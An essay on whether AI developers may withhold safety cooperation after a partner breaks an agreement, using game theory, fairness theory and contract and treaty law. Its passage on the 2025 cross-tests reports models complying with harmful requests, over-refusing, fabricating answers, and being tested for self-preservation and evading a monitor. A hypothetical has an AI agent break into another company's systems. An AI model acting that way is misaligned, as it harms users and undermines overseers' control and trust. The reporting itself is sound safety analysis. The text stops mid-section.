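# Whether AI developers may withhold safety cooperation after a partner defects

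## What AI developers share for safety, and what counts as defection

Safety cooperation is the help that competing AI developers give one another to reduce the risks of their models. They share data about safety problems, test each other's models and warn of threats. In September 2026, OpenAI was working on safety issues with two of its top competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

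Such help is only worth much if the partner keeps its side of the arrangement. A partner defects when it fails to do what the arrangement requires. The other developer then has to decide whether to keep cooperating or to suspend its own cooperation, which is called withholding. One view is that withholding is fair reciprocity, since nobody has to keep giving to a partner that only takes. An opposing concern is that withholding may harm outsiders, who bear the risks that the arrangement reduces but are not party to it and have broken no promise. A middle position borrows from international law and allows withholding only as a limited, temporary means of bringing the partner back into cooperation. Few authors have asked this question about AI companies, so most of the arguments come from game theory, ethics and law and need to be applied to AI developers with some care. The answer also depends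 a good deal on what the developers have promised each other, which is less than one might expect.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main standing arrangement. It began work in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure channels for sharing safety information. Its member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum announced it on 28 March, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The six companies sharing under it are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

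Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions) or data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data). Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, and members may share the attackers' apparent identities, their methods and the technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's capacity to act on its own. The Forum had already tried similar sharing on a small scale. For instance, when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

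The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including better threat detection, safety evaluations and fine-tuning a model to close a known safety gap. A company that receives a rival's jailbreak report may use it to patch its own model, but not to make its product more attractive in some unrelated way.

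The only public account of what members have shared comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also drawn on the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity, and it planned a trial of sharing with companies outside the Forum. The update does not give the number of items shared or break them down by company. That is understandable for confidential material, but it prevents the public from telling which members share a lot and which mostly receive.

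The public record contains even less about enforcement. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, and its announcement, progress update and later brief do not mention a penalty for withholding information, a way to expel a member or anyone who would hear a complaint, though confidential terms may exist. The brief describes sharing as reciprocal and heavily dependent on trust, and warns that its value "erodes quickly" if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It does not discuss the fear most relevant here, that a partner will use what others share without sharing its own information.

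The Forum's brief distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in both directions, from incident reporting, which is formal notice to a public authority after a defined event and is usually required by law. It suggests that voluntary sharing is better suited to near-misses and minor incidents. So a member that keeps quiet about a near-miss at its own lab may be letting the others down without breaking any of the Forum's published rules.

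### Cross-testing between OpenAI and Anthropic

Cross-testing, in which two developers run safety tests on each other's models, requires more from the partners than passing on a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in June and early July 2025, and each published its results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The tests covered sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), readiness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and whistleblowing, and the ability to get around human oversight. In much of the testing, an automated auditor, a version of Claude, held long simulated conversations with each model, and another instance of Claude scored the results. The misuse scores, for example, were averaged over about 1,000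 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. In a separate test, a model had to finish an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting the harmful one.

OpenAI (2025) ran its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests covered the instruction hierarchy (whether a model follows the developer's rules when a user tries to override them), resistance to jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming.

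Both companies loosened some of the safety filters that sit outside the model in their APIs, the interfaces through which programmers send requests, because those filters would have blocked the test prompts. Each let a competitor see how its models behave with part of their protection off. This was a temporary concession to a tester, which is different from lowering the protections on a product the public uses.

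The tests found weaknesses in both companies' models. When a system prompt encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied with plainly harmful requests from simulated users, including some for help shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better on most of the tests. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in OpenAI's hallucination tests, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

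Both companies were right not to use the numbers to rank the models. Anthropic's testing software suited Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues also left out the flagship o3-pro, which did not work with their tools, and could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Limits like these were not imposed in bad faith in 2025, but they show how much the value of cross-testing depends on the access the host allows. A reluctant partner could restrict that access enough to make the tests nearly useless without breaking the terms of an agreement.

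The exercise also created no ongoing duty to repeat it. OpenAI warmly supported developers holding each other accountable. Bowman and colleagues welcomed further outside tests of Anthropic's models, but expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of their safety evaluations, because these take a lot of organising and openly released test materials reach more people. If either company had simply declined a second round, that would have been hard to call defection.

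A legally binding agreement would have changed this, and in 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed one and made some progress towards it. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* is the original report, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the fullest short account of the terms. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would agree not to keep the other's data.

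The outcome of the deal is unclear. Mint described the negotiations as still under way, and so did Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, who added that details might change. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and had then been "abandoned for unknown reasons", quoting a summary on the podcast The AI Daily Brief. Mint and Rai both relied on The Information, and Ehsan relied on the podcast's summary, so none of these reports is independent confirmation. The Information's headline said the companies had "neared" a deal, and its article opens by looking to "the recent past" for a safety idea. Both details fit talks that had stopped better than talks in progress. No signed agreement had been reported by early December 2026.

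The two companies continued to work together in other ways, so if a negotiation over one kind of cooperation did fail, it evidently did not stop their other cooperation. In early December they issued a joint statement about mathematical weaknesses in some encryption methods, which their experts had found while testing unreleased models. iDNES.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that they told the US government at once, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

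### Broken contracts, broken pledges and disappointment

Even if the cross-testing agreement did collapse and one company was to blame, that company would not have defected, because its duty to open its models to the other never came into force. The case is useful because it is easily mistaken for a betrayal. People complain about at least three kinds of conduct by rivals, and only some of that conduct can support a claim to withhold cooperation in return.

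Breach of contract is the clearest kind of defection, because the parties have written down their obligations and a court or arbitrator can decide whether one of them fell short. Under the proposed terms, a company that secretly kept its rival's test data would have been in breach, whatever its motives. Defection is harder to identify under the Forum's agreement. In the published description, its firmest terms restrict members to using the information they receive for permitted purposes, and there is no stated duty to share information. A member that used a rival's vulnerability report commercially would therefore break an express term, while one that never contributed a report might not break any.

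Public pledges are weaker, and there are now many of them. On 29 September 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to oversee those controls, independent outside assessment and a board committee to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and all these commitments are voluntary. In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined several governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security and committed to early warnings and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce this, and that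 Google and Meta had not signed.

A company that wants to respond to another company's broken pledge faces two difficulties. First, the pledge may have no deadline, which makes a breach harder to identify. The Accord had few firm deadlines until a meeting in early December, when the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. After that date, a failure to do so is at least visible. Second, a pledge made to the public or a government is not obviously owed to a rival. A pledge most resembles a cooperative arrangement when several companies make the same promise and each relies on the others to keep it, as with the early warnings in the Paris call. A single company's promise about its own conduct resembles one less.

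OpenAI's promise about outside evaluators falls between these cases. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the access of an employee. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment, and that OpenAI seemed to be retreating from it by citing only the weaker Accord. He added that the pilot, which OpenAI called a first phase, might still lead to the full promise. Because the original pledge had no deadline, the November terms may be disappointing, but they do not show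 that OpenAI has broken its word. Anthropic also has at best a weak claim that the promise was made to it.

A developer can disappoint a rival without defecting, for example by walking away from talks, releasing a model sooner than the rival thinks wise, or contributing little where no minimum has been set. Such conduct may deserve criticism, but it isn't defection because no arrangement required the developer to act otherwise. If the rival responds by withholding cooperation the two had agreed on, the rival is the first to break the agreement.

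Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own safety standards body, which they hope to launch in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the body would write rules for reporting safety incidents and spell out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. This could change what counts as defection, since some conduct that is now only disappointing would breach a stated rule, at least for companies that had joined.

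### Three responses that are easy to confuse

"Retaliation" is too loose a word for the several ways a developer can respond when a partner defects. One response is withholding, in which the developer stops or delays safety help it was giving the partner, for example by no longer sending vulnerability reports or by postponing a joint test. The immediate effect is to make the partner less able to find and fix faults, which puts the people those faults endanger at greater risk.

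Cutting off commercial access is a business measure in which a developer stops selling a partner its models or services, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. A company may have ordinary contractual grounds for this, and the partner can often buy elsewhere. But the 2025 cross-tests ran through the same API that paying customers use, so a developer that closes a rival's account also blocks cross-testing unless it makes an exception for safety work.

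Relaxing safeguards means lowering the protections on one's own models because a rival has lowered its own. Some developers' safety frameworks leave room for this. It takes nothing away from the rival, which may even welcome it. The risk falls on the developer's own users and anyone else its models could harm, so A cannot justify the step by arguing that B has forfeited A's help. A would have to argue from competitive pressure, or claim that its own caution no longer does much good once the rival's model is available.

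### The prisoner's dilemma, and developers A and B

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model in game theory of the temptation to take without giving. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual numbers, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 1.

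| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B can reason in the same way, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns at exploiting each other is also worse than steady cooperation, since each player gets 5 over two rounds instead of 6.

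A can respond to B's last move only if the game is repeated. Suppose B defects while A cooperates, so B gets 5 points and A gets 0. If A then withholds cooperation and B keeps defecting, each gets 1. A gets one point more than in the previous round, and B gets four fewer. In the model, A's gain represents self-protection and B's loss represents pressure on the partner, which are the two reasons for withholding.

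Whether safety cooperation has this structure depends on what the developers share. A company that warns a rival about an attacker who threatens them both may lose nothing, and may gain if the rival catches the attacker first. In that case, it has no temptation to withhold the warning. A company that discloses its own incident, however, faces embarrassment and questions from customers, while its rivals get most of the benefit of the lesson. The table also includes only two players. When A and B go from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, their joint score drops from 6 to 2, but this score excludes the harm to outsiders.

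In a hypothetical case, developers A and B have a written agreement that is firmer than anything the Forum has described in public. Each must alert the other urgently when it learns of a threat to the other's models, take part in a round of cross-testing every year, and share its safety research early. Each must also report its own serious incidents to the other. Then an AI agent that B is testing breaks into an outside company's systems, and B conceals the incident.

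This breaches an express obligation, and B's motive fits the table well, since B keeps receiving A's alerts and research while avoiding the downsides of being candid itself. A has lost the chance to check its own agents for the same fault, which leaves people unknowingly exposed to harm if A's agents behave the same way. When A finds out, it has a draft research paper ready to send to B, a cross-test scheduled for the spring, and fresh evidence that someone is preparing an attack on B's models. Withholding the paper would deprive B of a few weeks' head start. Cancelling the test could leave faults undiscovered on both sides. If A responds to B's silence by withholding the warning, B's users may be harmed.

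## The case for withholding as reciprocity

A agreed to give B its warnings, research and testing time because B agreed to do the same for A. Reciprocity means making one's cooperation depend on the partner's, and on this view, when B hid its incident, it took away A's reason for helping. Game theory, a moral principle about free riders and contract law all give the view some support, but they support different amounts of withholding. The difference matters when A has to decide whether to hold back a draft paper or a warning.

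### Deterring defection in a repeated game

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, A can respond to B's defection in later rounds, so B's choice depends on how much it cares about those rounds. Game theorists measure this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. One point in the next round is worth δ points to B now, one point two rounds away is worth δ², and so on. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the arrangement will end. If that chance is 10 per cent each round, even a perfectly patient B has a δ of 0.9.

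The standard letters for the four payoffs are T for temptation (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0).

Suppose A cooperates until B defects and then withdraws permanently. If B always cooperates, it gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If B defects, it gets T once and P in every later round, because its best reply to a partner that will never cooperate again is to defect too. That adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). B does at least as well by cooperating if

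R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So the threat of permanent withdrawal deters B as long as B values the next round at least half as much as the present one. B cannot avoid this by waiting, because it faces the same comparison in every round.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy. A cooperates first and then copies B's previous move, so B can win A back by cooperating again. This gives B another way to exploit A. B can defect once, cooperate in the next round while A is withholding, and then carry on as before. Over those two rounds B gets T + δS, where steady cooperation would have given it R + δR. The manoeuvre does not pay if T + δS ≤ R + δR, which means

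δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

B could also defect forever against tit-for-tat. This would give it the same payoffs as defecting against permanent withdrawal, so δ must also be at least 0.5. With these payoffs, 2/3 is the stricter condition. If B's δ were 0.6, permanent withdrawal would deter it but tit-for-tat would not.

Both results hold only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If A and B know when their arrangement ends, B has nothing to lose by defecting in the final round. A can foresee this and has no reason to cooperate in that round either. The threat to withhold cooperation in the final round then can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A single pilot such as the 2025 cross-tests therefore gives each company little to threaten the other with, unless both expect to work together again.

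### How long a suspension has to last

Permanent withdrawal is a harsh penalty to threaten for one concealed incident. To deter B, A only needs a suspension long enough to offset B's gain from defecting. Suppose that after a defection both sides stop cooperating for a fixed number of rounds and then start again. B gains T − R, or 2 points, by defecting. B then loses R − P, also 2 points, in each suspended round, but discounts those losses because they come later.

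With a δ of 0.9, the first suspended round costs B 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points. That is less than the 2 it gained, so a one-round suspension leaves B slightly ahead. A second round costs it another 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, for a total of 3.42. Two rounds are therefore the shortest sufficient suspension. A less patient partner needs a longer one:

| Length of suspension | Lowest δ at which it deters B |
|---|---|
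| 1 round | 1 |
| 2 rounds | about 0.62 |
| 3 rounds | about 0.54 |
| Permanent | 0.5 |

A's threat to withhold is credible because, while B is not cooperating, A gets 1 point by withholding and 0 by helping. But both companies would gain by agreeing to end the suspension early, and B has less to fear from the threat if it expects A to give in.

A can also shorten the suspension by making B cooperate first, as tit-for-tat does. If B must resume all its duties, including the overdue incident report, while A is still withholding, B gets 0 in that round instead of the usual 3. It therefore loses 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points, and a one-round suspension is enough.

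A must suspend cooperation for longer if B conceals its defection. If B defects for three rounds before A finds out, it gains 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 points, and its losses count for less because they start later. B would lose about 5.01 points over four suspended rounds and about 5.97 over five, so A now needs five to outweigh B's gain.

Nobody has measured what a real AI company gains by keeping an incident quiet, so A can't use these figures to decide how many weeks to wait. But they suggest that frequent exchanges are easier to protect than rare ones. B has more reason to behave if it expects another research draft next month than if its next benefit is a cross-test in a year, when the arrangement may no longer exist. The figures also assume that A never mistakes an honest partner for a defector, and such mistakes can make strict reciprocity harmful.

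### Five factors for cooperation between AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies when all three worked at OpenAI. In their model, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in developing AI responsibly, and defects if it does not. Let p be the probability that one company gives to the other's cooperating. The first company should cooperate if

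p × (value of mutual cooperation) + (1 − p) × (value of cooperating alone)

is greater than

p × (value of defecting against a cooperator) + (1 − p) × (value of mutual defection).

Each of their five factors changes one term of this comparison in favour of cooperating. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short version of the paper, illustrates the factors with examples, mostly from other industries.

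| Factor | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate | Companies disclose how much they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | EU rules required lead-free solder, so a rival that kept using lead did little harm to firms that complied |
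| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperator gains less | A maker of non-standard USB connectors has few devices to sell them for |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse for everyone | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

Reciprocity affects two of the factors that favor cooperation. Askell and colleagues explain in a note that, in a repeated game, the promise of reciprocity makes cooperating today more valuable (shared upside) and the threat of retaliation makes betrayal less valuable (low advantage). The game may then resemble a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

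Putting the prisoner's dilemma payoffs into their formula shows how large this change can be. In a single round, no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile. In the repeated game, each company chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. With a δ of 0.9, mutual cooperation gives each company 30 points over the whole game, and mutual defection gives each 10. If one company starts by cooperating and the other always defects, the first gets 9 and the second gets 14. A should then cooperate if p is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. With a δ of 0.6, p has to be above 50 per cent.

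This is probably the best argument for reciprocity, because it concerns whether A would enter the agreement at all. If A can withhold, it can risk cooperating with a rival it barely trusts. If A promised never to withhold, B would get 5 points a round for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so A would do better not to sign.

However, the model does not apply neatly to safety help. Cooperation in the model means developing one's own AI systems responsibly, so a company that retaliated in kind would be relaxing its own safeguards. Askell and colleagues do not recommend this, and they do not discuss whether a company should stop sending a rival safety information. They do propose rewards or penalties tied to safety standards, such as public praise or criticism and early access to new computing hardware. Withholding a research draft is closer to withholding early access to hardware than to anything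 in the model.

They also give reasons for caution. If AI advances very quickly, its development may be more like a one-shot game than a repeated one, which weakens the incentive to cooperate and leaves A with less future cooperation to threaten to withhold. One company's loss of trust can also make another less trusting, until neither cooperates, so they see value in some forgiveness. They suggest that companies open up gradually, since a partner then has less to gain by defecting at any one stage. A could do this by sharing a little, checking that B has done the same, and only then sharing more.

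### Fair play and the free rider

The argument from fairness does not depend on how B reacts, whereas a deterrent is justified only if it might deter. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put the argument forward in his 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict what each of them may do, those who have accepted the restrictions have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he added that the arrangement must be just and that the person bound by the duty must have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

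The condition about accepting benefits answers an objection from Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Nozick thought that someone who had enjoyed the broadcasts from his window did not owe them a day of his time. An AI company that reads a jailbreak a rival has published for everyone is in roughly the same position as that listener, but B is not, because it accepted A's help under an agreement that it then broke.

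So B has treated A unfairly, but the principle does not directly settle whether that releases A from its own duties. Hart held that the duty to follow the rules is a duty to the other participants who follow them. If A owed B its cooperation because B was also bearing the scheme's burdens, B loses that claim to the extent that it stops bearing them. A can then withhold the draft paper, and B has no standing to call that unfair.

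This release is limited, because B may have kept its other promises, and A still owes it something in return for those. In a larger scheme, A also owes cooperation to everyone else who has kept the rules. If one of the six companies sharing through the Frontier Model Forum broke the rules, another could fairly stop sending material to that company, but it would have no grounds for withholding material from the other four. Hart's principle also depends on there being rules to break, so it doesn't release A when another member merely contributes little.

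Even if B has lost the right to complain, A may still be wrong to withhold. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that an intolerant sect has no title to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, but that this does not give the others a right to suppress it, since third parties may object on grounds of their own. Similarly, B may lose its complaint against A by staying silent, while B's users keep theirs. Rawls also distinguished obligations that people take on by joining a scheme from natural duties, such as helping someone in danger when the risk or loss to oneself is not excessive. B's free riding can cancel A's obligations under a scheme they share, but not a duty that A would have had without any agreement with B.

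### Withholding performance in contract law

Contract lawyers have worked out in more detail when one party's failure excuses the other. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules of private law, covers this in article 7.1.3 of its Principles of International Commercial Contracts, which parties can choose to adopt. If both parties must perform at the same time, either may withhold performance until the other offers its own. If one must perform first, the other may withhold performance until the first has performed.

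If B will not open its models for the spring cross-test, A may keep its own closed too. The hidden incident is harder because B has probably kept part of the bargain. When one party has performed in part, UNIDROIT (2004), in its commentary on an earlier edition, allows the other to withhold only where this would normally be consistent with good faith. If B had missed one minor report and kept every other promise, A could hardly suspend the whole agreement in good faith.

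The rules on suspension in the 1980 UN convention on international sales (CISG) are a useful model, although the convention covers goods and so would not govern a safety agreement. Under article 71, reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 71 CISG*, a party may suspend its performance if it becomes apparent that the other will not perform a substantial part of its obligations. This must result from a serious deficiency in the other party's ability to perform or its creditworthiness, or from its conduct in preparing or carrying out the contract. The suspending party must give notice immediately and must continue performing if the other provides adequate assurance that it will perform.

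Article 71 covers a failure that one party can foresee. A digest of cases by UNCITRAL (2016), the UN's trade law commission, reports that some courts have also allowed withholding after an actual breach, based on a general principle of reciprocity that they find in the convention as a whole. The digest also reports limits on the right to suspend. A buyer could not suspend when only 420 kg of a 22,400 kg delivery, under 2 per cent, failed to match the contract. Parties that did not give proper notice could not rely on the right. One buyer lost it because he had already bought replacement goods, from which the court concluded that he no longer wanted the contract enforced.

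The same limits would suit A and B. A should tell B at once what it is suspending and which failure prompted the suspension, since B can hardly correct a failure that A has not named. A should also intend to resume cooperating. If it has already decided to leave the arrangement, it should say so rather than call its departure a suspension.

UNIDROIT notes that a declaration will sometimes be adequate assurance, while in other cases the worried party may reasonably ask for a guarantee from a third person. B has already deceived A once, so a promise to report next time would give A little assurance. B could disclose the incident in full and let an outside auditor check its incident records. If B refuses to give any assurance, A may have grounds to end the agreement. In one of UNIDROIT's illustrations, an agent submits false expense vouchers. Although the sums are trivial, the client may terminate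 the contract because the agent has shown that he cannot be trusted. B's concealment could likewise matter more than the incident itself.

A developer that merely regrets its agreement has no right to withhold cooperation. Under UNIDROIT's rules on hardship, a party can ask to renegotiate when events have fundamentally upset the balance of a contract, but the request does not entitle it to withhold performance in the meantime.

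Lawyers disagree about how much a party may withhold. Nyer (2006), in *Withholding Performance for Breach in International Transactions*, distinguishes two purposes that match the two reasons for withholding in the prisoner's dilemma. If a buyer has received 75 per cent of the goods and only wants to protect itself, it should keep back 25 per cent of the price. If it wants to press the seller into performing, keeping back 25 per cent is useless, because a seller who no longer cares about the last quarter of the sale can keep the money for the goods already delivered. Nyer therefore argues that the buyer may withhold the full price, provided the seller can still put things right at a reasonable cost.

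Nyer favours self-help because he is writing about international trade, where courts are often too remote or too slow to help. AI developers are in a similar position, since the Forum has published no means of enforcing its agreement. Pressure also has a purpose here, because B can still disclose its incident. But Nyer would not allow withholding that does excessive harm to the other party or to the public. In France, for example, private contractors may not suspend work under government contracts, because public services have to continue.

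His distinction helps sort what A might withhold. Withholding the draft paper protects A from giving a research lead to a rival that gives nothing back, and it also puts some pressure on B. Withholding the warning about an attack on B's models gives A no such protection, because A would lose almost nothing by sending it. The only remaining reason to withhold the warning is to pressure B, and much of that pressure would fall on B's users.

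The right to withhold performance varies between legal systems. Nyer quotes an English appeal judge who found no established doctrine in English law that lets a party suspend performance while keeping the contract in force. Developers that want this right should therefore write it into their agreement.

### Whether B's wrong excuses a wrong by A

If A promised help in exchange for help, its duty was conditional, and A does not break its promise by stopping when B fails to help. Contract law works this way. A party that rightfully suspends its performance commits no breach under the CISG, as UNCITRAL reports. UNIDROIT classes such conduct as excused non-performance, for which the other side cannot claim damages. The objection that A may not answer misconduct with misconduct assumes that withholding is misconduct, which is the point in dispute.

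This reply covers only what A owed B because of their agreement. It would not excuse A for publishing vulnerabilities that B had confided to it, or for using B's test data to improve a product. In an example from UNIDROIT, a buyer who has learned a seller's production secrets must keep them confidential even after properly terminating the contract. The reply also fails if A has misjudged the facts. Under the CISG, a party that suspends performance without good grounds is itself in breach, so A would have become the defector.

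### Promises made without conditions

It may also be that A promised to cooperate whatever B did. Someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants can't stop because the neighbour has forgotten to return a ladder, unless the two favours were part of one deal. Trans-Lex's *Principle of simultaneous performance; right to withhold performance* (2016), an entry in an online collection of commercial law principles, similarly allows withholding only between obligations that arise from the same contract and depend on each other. According to UNCITRAL, some courts have extended this to separate but closely linked contracts. B's unpaid bill for ordinary use of A's models would still be a poor reason to suspend a safety agreement.

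The objection succeeds for pledges to the public or to governments, such as the early warnings promised in the Paris call, unless the signatories made their promises conditional on one another's. A company relying on such a condition would need to point to explicit wording in the pledge.

Even within a reciprocal contract, some duties may be unconditional. The parties to a sale can expressly or implicitly give up the right to suspend performance. In a German case that UNCITRAL describes, a seller had agreed to take back some equipment, repair it and return it promptly. The court held that this agreement implicitly gave up the seller's right to suspend, so the seller could not withhold the equipment over money the buyer owed from earlier dealings.

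A's duty to alert B urgently to threats can be read the same way. Two companies that agree to send urgent alerts presumably want them to arrive even during a quarrel, and an alert that A withholds until B apologises may arrive after the attack. Sharing research early is not urgent in this way and looks much more like one side of an exchange. So on the most natural reading of their agreement, A may withhold its draft paper until B reports the incident, but must send the warning immediately.

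## The case against withholding safety cooperation

Suppose A and B had written a harsher agreement that let either one suspend all cooperation, including urgent alerts, once the other broke a term. B hides its incident, and A withholds the warning about the planned attack on B's models. B has no grounds for complaint because it accepted those terms, but the people who use B's models do, since the attack may harm them and they neither agreed to the terms nor hid the incident.

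The case against withholding starts from the view that a developer owes safety cooperation mainly to people outside the agreement, and that a partner's breach does not cancel this obligation. The partner's engineers read the developer's safety alerts, but most of the people those alerts protect have never heard of the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes the purpose of its own information sharing as addressing AI risks to "public safety and security".

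### Duties to a partner and duties to outsiders

Some of A's duties to B are for B's own sake. Early access to research gives B a head start, so B bears the loss if A stops providing it. Other duties protect third parties by helping B. An alert about an attack lets B act to prevent harm, much of which would fall on B's users and on anyone the attacker could reach through B's models.

H. L. A. Hart's essay on natural rights, which supplied the fairness argument for withholding, also raises a difficulty for this view. Hart imagined a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but Hart held that the man owes the duty to the friend, who can insist on it or release him from it. By the same reasoning, A owes its alerts to B, and B's users merely benefit from them.

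Contract law gives outsiders little more. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, an outsider has a right under a contract only if the parties intended to give it one. Even then, the party that made the promise can use any defence against the outsider that it has against its partner. So if B's breach entitled A to suspend its alerts, A could rely on that breach against B's users too.

The outsiders' best claim therefore rests on Rawls's natural duty to help someone in danger, rather than on the agreement. The mother in Hart's example may have no rights under the promise, but if the man finds her lying injured on the floor, he has to call a doctor whatever her son has done. Similarly, A has evidence of an attack that B's users cannot discover for themselves, and it can pass that evidence on in minutes.

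This duty is much narrower than the agreement. It covers urgent dangers that A knows about and can easily reduce, and it does not require A to test B's models every spring or send B its drafts. The claim that A owes outsiders all of its safety cooperation requires a broader duty. That duty might come from A's part in creating the danger, since a company that profits from a risky technology plausibly owes the public more than a bystander does. But A could often meet it without helping B in particular, for example by publishing its research.

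Publication isn't always possible, however. The Forum plans to share some tools privately because they are too sensitive to release. If A withholds such material from B, B's users have no other way to benefit from it.

### Failing to help and exposing people to danger

A could reply that it harms nobody by keeping quiet, because the attacker harms B's users and A only fails to prevent it. Most people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and common-law courts have traditionally imposed no general duty to rescue a stranger. If A had never looked for threats to B's models, nobody would accuse it of endangering B's users.

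But A has looked, and is now withholding the warning as leverage. The pressure on B comes from the danger of the attack, so A's plan depends on leaving B's users exposed. Withholding a research draft is different because the pressure comes from losing a head start, which mostly harms B itself.

B may have come to rely on A's alerts and cut its own monitoring. If A then stops without notice, B's users are less safe than if A had never promised anything. Common-law courts are similarly more willing to hold someone liable if they take charge of a helpless person and then leave that person worse off. A can avoid leaving B's users worse off by giving a month's notice, so that B has time to rebuild its monitoring. But notice doesn't help when A already has evidence of a particular attack.

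### Article 60 of the Vienna Convention

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) addresses a related problem in article 60, which sets out what a state may do if another state breaks a treaty. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

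*Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) cites commentators who argue that a trivial violation of an essential provision may not count as a material breach. B's concealment would probably be serious enough to count, because an agreement to reduce risk depends on the partners admitting when something has gone wrong.

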